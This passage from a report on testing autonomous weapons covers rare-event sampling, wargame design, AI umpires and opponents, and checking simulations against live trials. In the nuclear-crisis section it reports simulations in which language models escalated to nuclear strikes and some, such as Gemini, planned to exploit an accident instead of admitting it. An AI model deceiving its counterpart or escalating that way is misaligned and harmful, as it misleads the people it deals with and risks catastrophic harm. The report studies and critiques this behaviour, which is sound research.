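The saving depends on knowing that the other encounters are safe. If the software also fires wrongly in 1 in 1,000 ordinary encounters, the true rate is about 11 in 10,000, but a team that runs only hard encounters will still estimate 1 in 10,000. It should run some ordinary encounters too. If half of its 1,000 runs are hard and half ordinary, each hard failure has a weight of 0.02 and each ordinary one a weight of 1.98. With the expected five hard failures and no ordinary ones, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. A single ordinary failure would raise it to about 21 in 10,000.

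One event can change the estimate this much because the team has sampled too few of the ordinary cases. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, describes the same problem. If testers rarely sample failures that have substantial probability, the weights become extremely large and the estimate can become useless, even when the test produces plenty of failures. Testers can check whether a few runs account for most of the total.

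If the team doesn't know which cases are hard, it can use subset simulation, which splits a rare failure into less rare stages. At the air base, the stages could be hostility scores above 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The team finds the tenth of runs that pass 0.5, generates more runs like them, finds the tenth of those that pass 0.7, and so on. With a 1 in 10 chance of passing each of the four stages, the failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and each stage needs perhaps 1,000 runs. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving vehicles, reports that practitioners already use such methods but find them hard to apply when scenarios have many variables. The method can also miss a sudden failure, such as a drone's score jumping from 0.2 to 0.95.

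### When the assumed mix is wrong

Every rate in the example depends on the assumption that hard encounters make up 1 per cent of the total. Suppose a new drone unit arrives with unreliable transponders, and hard encounters rise to 10 per cent. The rate of wrongful launches is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.

No number of runs would have revealed the mistake, because the team itself chose the mix of encounters to simulate. A million runs with the wrong mix would have given a very precise estimate of 1 in 10,000.

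The results for ACAS X show how much the mix can matter. Lee and colleagues reproduce figures from the US Federal Aviation Administration for both collision-avoidance systems on three sets of simulated encounters:

| Encounter set | Encounters | ACAS X: near collisions per 10,000 | TCAS: near collisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
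| SA01 | 100,000 | 187 | 411 |

ACAS X's rate is more than 100 times higher on the third set than on the first. With so many encounters, chance can't explain the difference. ACAS X does better than TCAS on all three sets, which suggests that a comparison between two systems may be less sensitive to a wrong mix of encounters than the rate itself.

The team can check whether its mix is wrong by counting real encounters. The base's radar and transponder logs would show how many friendly drones return without transmitting, and the team could compare this with the 1 per cent it assumed. If it has kept a failure rate for each type of encounter, it can recalculate the overall rate without new runs. It can also tell the commander in advance that the system breaks the limit once hard encounters exceed 1 per cent. Logs are less helpful for a war that hasn't started, because the traffic and the rate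 of damaged transponders may be quite different then.

### When frequency is the wrong measure

Sitorus and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the likeliest one, and estimating the probability of failure. The truck's 94.6 per cent collision rate measures how well the search found failures, and the real truck might almost never meet the sensor errors that caused them. The 2,000 random runs without a collision don't show that the truck is safe, because by the rule of three they only put its collision rate below about 1 in 670, and only for that manoeuvre and that model of sensor errors. Thousands of less likely failure sequences may together be more probable than the likeliest one, so its probability is not the overall probability of failure.

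The team needs searches to find faults, and weighted or random samples to estimate how often those faults cause failures. An engineer can repair a fault without knowing its frequency, but a commander can't tell from a list of faults whether the system meets a failure limit of 1 in 10,000.

An enemy complicates this, because the frequency of a condition is meaningful only if nobody creates that condition to defeat the weapon. Fog doesn't become more common because the software handles it badly. But if red learns that the software fires on friendly drones that don't reply, it can jam the transponders and make every friendly drone a hard case. In the example, the rate for those drones then rises from the team's estimate to 1 in 100, and past records of transponder failures can't be used to predict when red will start jamming.

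For the limit on wrongful engagements, the team should therefore report one rate for ordinary traffic and another for the worst interference it thinks red can manage. The limits on decoys and on defence apply only under attack, so the team should check them against the most damaging raid that any search or trained attacker has found, however unusual it looks. The outcome of that raid still depends partly on chance, so the team can repeat it under 1,000 random combinations of weather, radar noise and airliner traffic and count how often the base holds out. It shouldn't average the result with results from raids that are easier to stop and that red has no reason to fly.

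## Wargames with human players and language models

With enough runs, the team can estimate how often the base-defence system fires on a friendly drone, but not what people will do. The operator may notice the wrong label and stop the launch, or she may trust the software. If an interceptor lands across the border, the neighbouring state's officers have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack, and the base commander then has to respond to what they do. Opponents trained to win, such as the AI in the Mindgame tournament, can't replace these people.

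A wargame can also replace some of the guesses in the software runs. For example, if officers play the neighbour's headquarters in 20 games, their decisions will at least give a range for how many drones the neighbour might launch when an interceptor crosses the border.

### Designing the game

Suppose an interceptor has followed a drone over the border and killed two farmers. One team of players acts as the base commander and her staff, and another as the neighbour's military headquarters. A control group briefs both teams, collects their moves and decides what happens. Its designers can bias the result without meaning to:

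| Design choice | In this game | How it can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Base commander, operator, neighbour's headquarters | With no political leader in the game, nobody can tell the neighbour's officers to wait |
| Information | Blue knows the launch was a mistake, while the neighbour sees only a missile | If both teams hear the same briefing, there is nothing to misread |
| Objectives | Protect the base and avoid a wider fight | A team told only to protect the base has little reason to hold back |
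| Moves | Apologise, protest, close the airspace, strike the launcher | A list with ten kinds of strike and one apology makes striking look normal |
| Time | 30 minutes per move | A short deadline leaves no time to call the other side |

To learn how an opponent interprets the actions of an autonomous weapon, the designers need a control version of the game that differs in only one respect. They could tell half of the neighbour's teams that a crew fired the interceptor and the other half that software fired it, then compare how often each group retaliates.

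A single game can show that retaliation is possible, but not how likely it is. To estimate how often players retaliate, designers have to repeat the game with new players, which is expensive. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that much of a wargame's value lies in how and why players decide, particularly if people play it only once or twice, so they regard the discussion afterwards as essential. League and Dawson, in War on the Rocks in September 2026, complain that even games their designers describe as analytic are usually run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables. They add that games give players a strong bias towards action, so a retaliation rate from a wargame is probably too high.

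### Who decides what happened

The control group's rulings shape everything the players see. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist, therefore describes the adjudicator as the dominant player rather than a neutral controller. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, takes up this argument and describes three main methods of adjudication. In the rigid method, fixed rules or tables give the result; in the free method, an umpire uses judgement; and in the semi-rigid method, the rules give a result that the umpire may change.

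Wargame umpires have used both rules and judgement since the nineteenth century. In the 1820s, umpires in Kriegsspiel, an early military wargame, resolved moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many had turned to their own judgement because the rules were too slow.

Rigid adjudication suits the shooting at the air base because the software simulation can calculate whether an interceptor hits. But no table gives the chance that the neighbour's government agrees to wait for an inquiry. Suppose the neighbour's team claims a 60 per cent chance of persuading it, which means rolling 9 or higher on a 20-sided die. An umpire who thinks the chance is 50 per cent will require 11 or higher. The umpire's opinion then decides whether the government waits if the roll is 9 or 10, which happens one time in ten.

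Epstein measured how much such rulings vary. He took 378 actions from nine games with scripted players and kept every die roll fixed, so an outcome could change only if the ruling did. Two AI models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as umpires. Running a model again changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when it could only adjust the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the number on its own.

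A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rulebook had produced. The number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other. A designer who checked only the overall success rate would have missed most of these changes. The changes matter because a conclusion may depend on a few events. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every re-run changed how often it appeared.

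Epstein's preprint has not been peer-reviewed. It tests AI umpires, and human umpires may vary more or less than they do. It also measures consistency rather than accuracy, and a rulebook gives the same answer every time even if that answer is wrong. The designers of the air base game can still use the method by giving a second umpire the same moves and die rolls and checking whether the neighbour still retaliates. They should also record the reason for each ruling and count how many rulings each conclusion depends on.

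### Simulating the operator

Human operators are hard to simulate, and their mistakes don't simply add to the software's. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, point out that a system whose AI is 95 per cent reliable may do worse in practice than one whose AI is 90 per cent reliable, if users of the first system struggle to correct its errors. Suppose one version of the air base's software mislabels 5 tracks in 100 and operators catch one error in five, while another version mislabels 10 in 100 and operators catch four in five. The first version leaves four wrong labels and the second leaves two.

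Many designs depend on an operator to correct the machine's errors, but Helmer and colleagues report that testers generally don't check effectively whether operators do so. Before 2003, the Army assumed that Patriot crews would correct the system's errors. Testers also often overlook the opposite mistake, in which an operator overrules software that was right. At the air base, the operator might order the system to hold fire because she mistakes an armed drone for one of her own.

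Testers can run software tens of thousands of times, but for most systems they can recruit tens of people at best. Suppose 30 operators at mock-up consoles each see the system label a friendly drone as hostile and prepare to fire. If all 30 stop the launch, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10, by the rule of three. Testers could show each operator more wrong labels, but she would soon start to expect them, whereas on real night shifts she might see none for months and stop checking.

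Replacing the human operator with a model doesn't solve this, because Helmer and colleagues say that nobody can yet model people's effect on these systems in a validated way. The team can still test how much the operator's skill matters by running the same raids with three simulated operators, who catch none, half and nearly all of the wrongful launches. If the system meets its limit on wrongful engagements only with the third operator, the case for fielding it depends on a level of skill that 30 volunteers can't demonstrate.

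### RAND's game with robotic vehicles

People may also use a weapon in ways that its engineers didn't expect. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) reports two games at RAND, a US research organisation. In both, a US company (usually 100 to 200 soldiers) fought a Russian force. The researchers adapted a commercial tabletop game and played it once as a baseline and once with AI. Their rules covered remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous ones, and countermeasures such as jamming.

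Compared with autonomous and crewed vehicles, the remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that were easy to exploit. Players used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often explicitly as bait. As they played, both sides discussed what the machines could and couldn't do, and changed how they used them.

The use of vehicles as bait is the most valuable result for a tester, because it changes which situations the weapon will face. A vehicle sent ahead to draw fire will face more ambushes than one that stays with its unit, so a simulation that assumes the vehicle stays with its unit would underestimate its losses. At the air base, a commander who considers friendly drones expendable might leave them in the air during a raid. That would raise the share of hard encounters, which the team had assumed to be 1 per cent.

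The apparent superiority of the autonomous vehicles is less well supported. The researchers wrote the rules and set the engagement statistics, so the result partly reflects their assumptions about machines that did not yet exist. They also ran only one game of each kind. Tarraf and colleagues recommend such games mainly for bringing operators and engineers together to write realistic requirements, and their results support that use.

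### Experts and language models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used a much larger game to study how experts would use an AI weapon. They recruited 214 people with national security backgrounds, in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis between a US carrier group and Chinese maritime militia boats near Taiwan. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

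In the first of two moves, each team chose rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the briefing described the weapon as more or less accurate and its crew as well or poorly trained. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

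China's attitude affected what the human teams did, but the weapon's stated accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. This is unwelcome for testers, who produce reliability figures so that commanders can set suitable rules, but it doesn't prove that experts ignore those figures. If the researchers split the teams evenly, only about 24 received each description of the weapon. With groups this small, an action chosen by half the teams would have to become nearly 30 percentage points more or less common for the change to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

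Lamparth and colleagues then gave the same game to three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, one model received the briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote their discussion and chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Some of the differences were towards restraint, as all three models were more likely than the experts to tell the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon more often than the experts, but only for automated targeting.

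Small changes to the set-up altered the results. When the models wrote a discussion before deciding, they chose more aggressive actions than when they answered directly. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the teams. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalation.

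The models were also poor at imitating different people. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the actions the models chose. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they should.

Newer models may do better, but a team should still check for these failures before it uses a language model in place of the air base's operator. If the model behaves the same whether its instructions describe a nervous recruit or a veteran, the team can't use it to test how the weapon's safety depends on who is on duty.

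### Language models as the opponent

A language model can also play red against human players. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which George Mason University's National Security Institute set 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries against ChatGPT, which played Russia. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters under naval escort. The two sides played five turns. The organisers' instructions to ChatGPT gave weights to different Russian institutions and penalised actions that risked escalation. A gamemaster checked its output for obvious errors.

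ChatGPT kept up pressure without starting open conflict. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships, halted oil exports, complained to the United Nations and released staged video. This split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument. The model was a useful opponent for finding disagreements within an alliance.

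The model was less convincing as Russia. The participants and four outside specialists found it too calm and orderly, since it made no nuclear threats and took none of the sudden risks they associate with Moscow. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty on escalation and partly to language models' tendency to give reasonable, consensus-style answers. The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy, and the Latvian attaché noticed that it had cited a maritime convention for a kind of safety zone the convention doesn't provide for.

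The organisers played only one game and had no human red team for comparison, so a retired general in the role might have had the same effect on the alliance as the model. At the air base, a model with similar instructions could make the neighbour look too forgiving. The designers should replay the crisis without the penalty and check whether the neighbour still stops at a protest.

Another approach is to let a language model make the decisions while a conventional simulation works out the results. *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how the laboratory connected language models to AFSIM, a simulation the US military uses to model weapons and battles. The test scenario has two blue players and one red, and each can be a person or a model. The team says it can have a new scenario running in less than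 two weeks, while planning a wargame may take months.

With this design, a language model never has to judge whether a missile hits, which removes one source of bad rulings. However, AFSIM can't determine whether a government believes an apology. The laboratory's announcement doesn't compare the models' decisions with those of human players, so for now it provides evidence of speed but not of realism.

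### Nuclear crises

The best-known games between language models concern nuclear war. Lamparth and colleagues cite an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which models acting independently tended to escalate and fell into arms races. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a more elaborate experiment at King's College London with the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

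Each model led one of two nuclear-armed states. It played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all. In every turn, a model went through these steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intended action.
4. It chose its real action, which could differ from the announced one, from a list of 30.

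The models chose from a list of actions that ran from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack, and they saw only verbal descriptions. Both sides moved at the same time. In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, and in 76 per cent at least one reached the level of threatening cities. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the list, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender.

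The share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon may be somewhat lower than 95 per cent. Payne counts every action at or above the level of a tactical strike, including two higher-level actions that are threats, not strikes. The simulation also included accidents, which raised a chosen action by one to three levels. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a lower-level action, which an accident then escalated.

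The accidents are the part of Payne's game most relevant to autonomous weapons. They occurred in 86 per cent of games, and only the side that had the accident knew that it was one, just as only blue knows that its interceptor crossed the border by mistake. Some models planned to exploit the confusion instead of explaining the accident. Gemini, for example, reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was and that it could use this to hold territory. A human commander might be tempted to do the same, so the designers of the air base game should let the blue team choose whether to admit the mistake.

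### Why the models escalate

Payne's adjudication rules may explain much of the escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side wins outright when it is five points ahead, and in games with a deadline, the side holding more territory at the end wins. Fighting wears down both armies, but mutual destruction ends the game only if both sides launch an all-out attack in the same turn.

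Under these rules, a concession widens the gap and loses more territory. The models saw the actions and results of earlier turns, so they could have worked this out. Another rule gives players a reason to use a tactical weapon, because until someone does, a threat against cities counts as a much weaker action in deciding territory. The scoring offers a simpler explanation for the absence of concessions than those suggested by Payne, who calls it puzzling and says it may come from the models' training or their concern for reputation.

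The written scenarios also encourage escalation. In one, allies will defect if a leader backs down. In another, both players read that success requires "decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with a deadline. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of them about national survival, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

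League and Dawson found much less escalation in a different game. Two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute, and the AI players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war at first, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations, and still avoided it after the designers gave red, one of the two states, new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the designers told red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

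League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. They acknowledge that they ran each version only a few times and that their game, unlike Payne's, had no set goals at first and no menu of moves. They don't know which difference mattered. Still, red used nuclear weapons without a menu in their third version, so a menu isn't necessary for escalation.

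Panda and Reddie attribute the models' escalation to their training text, though they admit this is only a plausible explanation. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts only in private meetings. A model trained on the published record would therefore overestimate how readily leaders escalate.

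Payne's own games are evidence against any single cause. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The menu and the scoring were the same as in the other games, so the model itself must matter. But GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario changed, so its disposition can't be the whole explanation. Payne suspects that training on human raters' preferences makes GPT-5.2 restrained until defeat seems certain, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

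A larger experiment could separate the causes. The designers would run every combination of these choices:

- red has a set objective, or chooses its own
- players pick from a menu, or write their moves freely
- the scoring rewards the higher action, or it doesn't
- one of three different models plays

That makes 24 combinations and, at 20 games each, 480 games. If nuclear use rises with the set objective for every model, League and Dawson are right about the main cause. If one model escalates in nearly every version and another in almost none, the models' training matters more. To test directly whether training text explains the escalation, researchers could further train a copy of one model on writing about de-escalation and compare it with the original.

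Freely written moves would need an umpire, which brings back the inconsistency that Epstein measured, so the designers should judge those games twice. They should also have some people play under Payne's scoring. If human teams used nuclear weapons about as often as the models did, the game's rules would be the more likely explanation. As League and Dawson point out, running the same model more often can't settle this, because every copy has the same biases.

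### Whether these games are wargames

Panda and Reddie make the more basic objection that a game with only AI players is a category error, because they define a wargame as a method for studying human judgement under strategic conditions. Such a game produces data about language models, while people still make the decisions in a real nuclear crisis. They would use models for supporting tasks such as writing scenarios, suggesting an adversary's possible replies and sorting through notes afterwards.

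League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal much more about models than about how people would fight. But they argue that human decision-makers will increasingly work with AI, so researchers should study how the AI reasons and how far people follow it. They would widen the definition to cover any decision-maker.

The objection is valid against anyone who cites Payne's 95 per cent as a forecast of what governments will do, but it is not a reason to stop testing a model that officers may consult in a crisis, whatever the test is called. However, a game in which the model commands a state alone is a poor test of an adviser, because nobody can question or reject its choice.

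None of these games measures how an autonomous weapon behaves. The software at the air base classifies tracks and doesn't read crisis briefings, so Payne's results can't help estimate how often it fires on a friendly drone. RAND's vehicle games and the choices of the 48 expert teams are relevant because they concern how people use weapons. The behaviour of GPT-5.2 or Claude matters at the air base only if the commander asks such a model what to do after the interceptor has crossed the border.

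If the real decision-maker is likely to consult a language model, the designers can give one to half of the blue teams as an adviser. They would record what it recommends, how often the team follows it, and whether teams with the model strike across the border more often than teams without it. They should play some of these games with a deadline and some without, because a model that recommends waiting when there is plenty of time may recommend a strike under a deadline. Whether to field such an adviser is a separate decision from whether to field the weapon.

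## Checking the simulation against reality

When DARPA moved its dogfighting agents from the simulator to the X-62A, it reported differences between simulated and live results but did not publish their size. A team that wants its simulation to count as safety evidence has to measure such differences and decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept.

How much checking a simulation needs depends on how people use the results. If the air base's crew only practises on it, a radar model that detects drones a little too early does little harm. If engineers use it to choose which live flights to make, an error wastes some flights. If it replaces flights that nobody can make, the error directly affects the fielding decision. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) says that simulations need more checking for test design than for training, and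 still more for evaluation. It also cautions that it is hard to tell whether a validation is sufficient.

### The US procedure

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), also known as Instruction 5000.61, covers every model that supports the department's decisions. A second document, Manual 5000.102, applies when simulated results stand in for live data in operational tests, which try a weapon under realistic conditions, or in live-fire tests of survivability and lethality. This manual is the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024). At the air base, the two together would require roughly these steps:

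1. The team states the intended use. It writes down the question, how it will run the simulation and which outputs it will use, for example "estimate launches at non-hostile aircraft per 10,000 encounters at this base, between dusk and dawn, to support a fielding decision".
2. The operational test agency, which runs such tests for its service, sets acceptability criteria. These fix how far simulated and live results may differ and how much uncertainty is tolerable. The simulated detection distance might have to be within 300 metres of the real one.
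3. The simulation's manager plans the comparison. The plan lists the outputs to compare, the conditions to vary, and any conditions that nobody will vary although they could matter. It also justifies the number of live trials.
4. The team collects comparison data under conditions that match the simulated ones. The data can come from the developer's trials, government tests, training or combat.
5. The team compares the two sets of results and estimates both random error and constant error.
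6. The operational test agency accredits the simulation for that use or refuses to. For live-fire tests, the organisations that run them decide.

The agency has to set its criteria at the beginning. If it waited for the results, someone under pressure to field the weapon could declare a gap of 15 percentage points acceptable.

The manual also forbids validating a simulation with data that engineers used to create, fit or train it. If they adjusted the radar model until it reproduced ten flights made in May, it will match those flights even if it predicts November flights badly. The team therefore needs data from new flights to validate it.

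One weakness is that the manager who develops the simulation is also responsible for verifying and validating it. The test agency's separate decision on accreditation partly makes up for this. The office of the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation also reviews the plans and analyses the results independently for programmes on its oversight list. However, the director can waive the rule that the simulation must be accredited before the runs whose results count.

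### Valid for one use and one range of conditions

No simulation is valid in general, because every model leaves things out and whether the omissions matter depends on the question. Even for one question, a simulation can be accurate in some conditions and wrong in others. If the live flights at the air base involved one to four drones in dry weather, they provide little evidence about a raid of 60 drones in rain. A coastal base also has gulls, whose radar returns may resemble those of drones. If engineers retrain the camera classifier, the old comparison of radar ranges still holds, but the team has to repeat any comparison that depended on camera images. Because such changes can invalidate earlier checks, Instruction 5000.61 requires a record of the exact version that the team checked.

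The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) explains that the services can accredit some models for a whole class of uses, but that these models still need a separate accreditation when they support a test. The new check can build on the earlier work and concentrate on what has changed.

The guidebook also advises against validating a simulation on overall mission success. Detection distance is a better choice, because live tests can measure it well and it strongly affects the mission. A simulation can also predict overall success correctly even when parts of it are wrong. If its radar detects drones too early and its interceptors miss too often, the two errors may cancel out in the tested raids but not in the next one.

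### What 20 live trials can show

The *Handbook on Statistical Design and Analysis* (Wojton, Avery and colleagues, 2019) describes statistical methods for comparing simulations with live data. A simple case with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the number of trials.

The simulation predicts that the base-defence system will stop 90 per cent of hostile drones. The team flies 20 target drones at the real system, which stops 14. If the true rate were 90 per cent, it would stop 14 or fewer only about 1 per cent of the time, so the live trials contradict the simulation.

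Now suppose the system stops 17 of the 20 drones. If the true rate were 90 per cent, it would stop 17 or fewer about 32 per cent of the time, so the result is consistent with that rate. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 62 to 97 per cent, so the trials would not rule out a system that lets through more than a third of the drones.

With fewer trials, the results are even less likely to contradict the simulation. If the team flies five drones and the system stops three, the result is still compatible with a 90 per cent success rate at the usual 5 per cent threshold. This wrongly rewards teams for doing little live testing, because their simulations are less likely to be contradicted.

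An equivalence test avoids this by assuming at the start that the simulation and reality differ by more than the acceptable amount, so the team needs data to show otherwise. An ordinary statistical test assumes that they agree, and the data can only count against that assumption. The Department of Defense points out that such a test can never prove agreement.

Suppose the criterion allows the real rate to be at most 10 points below the predicted 90 per cent. The team then has to show that the real rate is above 80 per cent. With 20 trials, 19 successes are not enough, because they are still consistent with a real rate of 78 per cent (the one-sided 95% lower limit). The system would have to succeed in all 20, and a system that stops 90 per cent of drones has only a 12 per cent chance of doing that. The team needs about 80 trials to give such a system a good chance of passing.

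A very large comparison has the opposite problem. With thousands of trials on both sides, a difference of half a percentage point can be statistically significant but have no practical effect on the base. The acceptability criterion deals with this too, because it specifies which differences matter.

#### Wrongful engagements

In the same 20 trials, the system fires on no friendly or civil aircraft. If each trial included one such aircraft, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrongful launches is about 14 per cent, close to the rule of three's estimate. The commander's limit is 1 in 10,000, about 1,400 times lower. Meeting that limit requires 30,000 encounters without a wrongful launch, which would take more than four years at 20 live encounters a day.

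The team could collect live encounters more cheaply by running the system at a working airfield with the launcher disconnected and recording what it would have fired on. At 200 encounters a night, it would collect 30,000 in 150 nights. But nearly all of them would involve airliners with working transponders on nights when nobody attacked, so the team would learn little about how the system handles silent friendly drones in the middle of a raid.

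For those cases, the team can validate only the quantities that lead to a wrongful launch. For example, it can fly friendly drones with dead transponders 20 times and record the hostility score for each flight. If the simulated scores lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the live ones between 0.7 and 0.85, the simulation scores friendly drones too low, which is a dangerous error even though no live score reached the firing threshold of 0.9. If the scores agree, the team has some reason to trust the simulated rate of wrongful launches. It still has to assume that the agreement extends to the rare encounters that score above 0.9, which 20 flights will probably not include.

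### Comparing more than the average

Two sets of results can have the same average but very different spreads. Suppose the simulated radar always detects drones between 3.8 and 4.2 kilometres away, with an average of 4. In 20 live flights, the real radar detects ten drones at 3 kilometres and ten at 5. That average is also 4 kilometres, so comparing the averages would not reveal the difference. If the drones fly towards the base at 40 metres per second and an operator needs 90 seconds to check a label, the operator always has enough time in the simulation but has only 75 seconds in half of the live flights.

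The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distributions. For every distance, the team calculates the share of detections that happened closer than that, once for the simulation and once for the live flights. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. None of the simulated detections happened closer than 3.8 kilometres, but half of the live ones did, so the gap at that distance is 0.5. With m simulated results and n live ones, a gap is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √((m + n)/(m × n)). For 1,000 simulated and 20 live detections, this threshold is 0.31, so the test detects the error.

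For some limits, only the slowest responses matter. The base's system has to obey 999 of 1,000 hold-fire orders within a second, and it could miss that target even with a good average delay. The Department of Defense gives an invented example of a missile-warning system that has to pass on each warning within 500 milliseconds. The average time might exceed the limit in two of the test conditions, but four conditions fail if 99 per cent of warnings have to be on time.

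#### Results under different conditions

Averaging over conditions can hide errors too. IDA (2015) lists this among the limitations of comparisons that the department has commonly used. Suppose the simulation predicts that the system stops 90 per cent of drones at any speed, while the real system stops all the slow ones and 80 per cent of the fast ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, both averages are 90 per cent, but the simulation does not show that fast drones are more likely to get through, which is the most useful fact for an attacker.

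One remedy is to test each condition separately and then combine the results. If the live result in each of four independent conditions would occur one time in ten under the simulation's prediction, no single result is convincing evidence against the simulation. Fisher's combined probability test, which adds the logarithms of the four probabilities, gives an overall probability of about 2 per cent, which is good evidence against it.

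Regression can also show where the simulation and live tests disagree. Analysts fit one statistical model to all the results, with factors such as speed and height, plus one for whether each result is live or simulated. If that last factor matters only for fast drones, they know which part of the simulation to repair. *Development of Wald-Type and Score-Type Statistical Tests to Compare Live Test Data* (Miller, 2023) describes a related approach that fits separate models to the live and simulated data and tests whether they differ.

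These methods work best if the team plans its flights for them. If every fast drone flew at night, nobody could tell whether speed or darkness caused the misses. With four factors at two values each (slow or fast, low or high, day or night, transponder on or off), there are 16 combinations. The team could fly each once and use the remaining four of its 20 flights for repeats, which show how much results vary under the same conditions. It should run the same 16 combinations in the simulation. Because each combination gets very few flights, 20 trials can reveal a large effect of speed but not a small one.

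When the simulation gives each flight its own chance of success, the team can check its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration means that predicted chances match actual success rates, so about eight of 20 flights with a predicted chance of 40 per cent should succeed. Discrimination means that flights with a high predicted chance succeed more often than flights with a low one. A simulation that predicts 90 per cent for every flight may be well calibrated and still not help the team tell which attacks are dangerous.

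#### Uncertainty on both sides

The simulated figure is also an estimate. In the 20-trial case, 14 live successes contradicted a prediction of 90 per cent, assuming that figure was exact. That assumption is reasonable after 10,000 simulated runs. But if the prediction came from only 20 runs, 18 of them successful, a gap as large as the one between 18 and 14 would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

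Live data is usually scarcer than simulated data. The Navy's Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed, for example, can simulate the same event tens or hundreds of times, while live testing supplies a few data points (IDA, 2015). In a worked example in the Department of Defense's guidebook, 8 of 22 simulated attempts succeed and 1 of 4 live attempts does, and the difference is not statistically significant. With four live attempts, the difference would have been significant only if all four had succeeded.

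### Uncertainty that more runs cannot remove

More runs reduce the error due to chance, but not the error from facts the team doesn't know, such as the share of friendly drones with dead transponders. The Department of Defense calls the second kind "knowledge uncertainty" and recommends keeping it separate from chance. To do this, the team picks a value for the unknown, does a full set of random runs, and repeats with other values. If the share of hard encounters could be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent, the team should report the whole range of rates, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, because an average would suggest that it knows how likely each share is.

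The largest unknowns usually lie outside the tested range. Under Manual 5000.102, testers should plan live trials to minimize extrapolation. Where no live data exist, they must report that limitation with the results, and sometimes the missing data rule out accreditation for those conditions.

Physical laws justify some extrapolation. In clear air, a radar's detection distance is proportional to the fourth root of how strongly the target reflects, so a drone that reflects a sixteenth as much is detected at half the distance. The team can use this to predict the detection distance for a drone it has never flown. The prediction fails if the main difficulty is telling the drone apart from gulls or ground reflections, which the formula leaves out.

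The Department of Defense also allows testers to validate a simulation in pieces when they can't test the whole. Testers then also need to check the connections between the pieces. If a radar model outputs height above sea level and an interceptor model takes height above the ground as input, each can be correct on its own, but the simulated interceptors will miss every target at a base on a plateau.

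### Physics, operators and the enemy

A simulation of the air base combines parts that testers can validate to very different degrees.

| Part | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, flight and weapons | Measure them on a range | Rare weather, rare faults and conditions too dangerous to stage |
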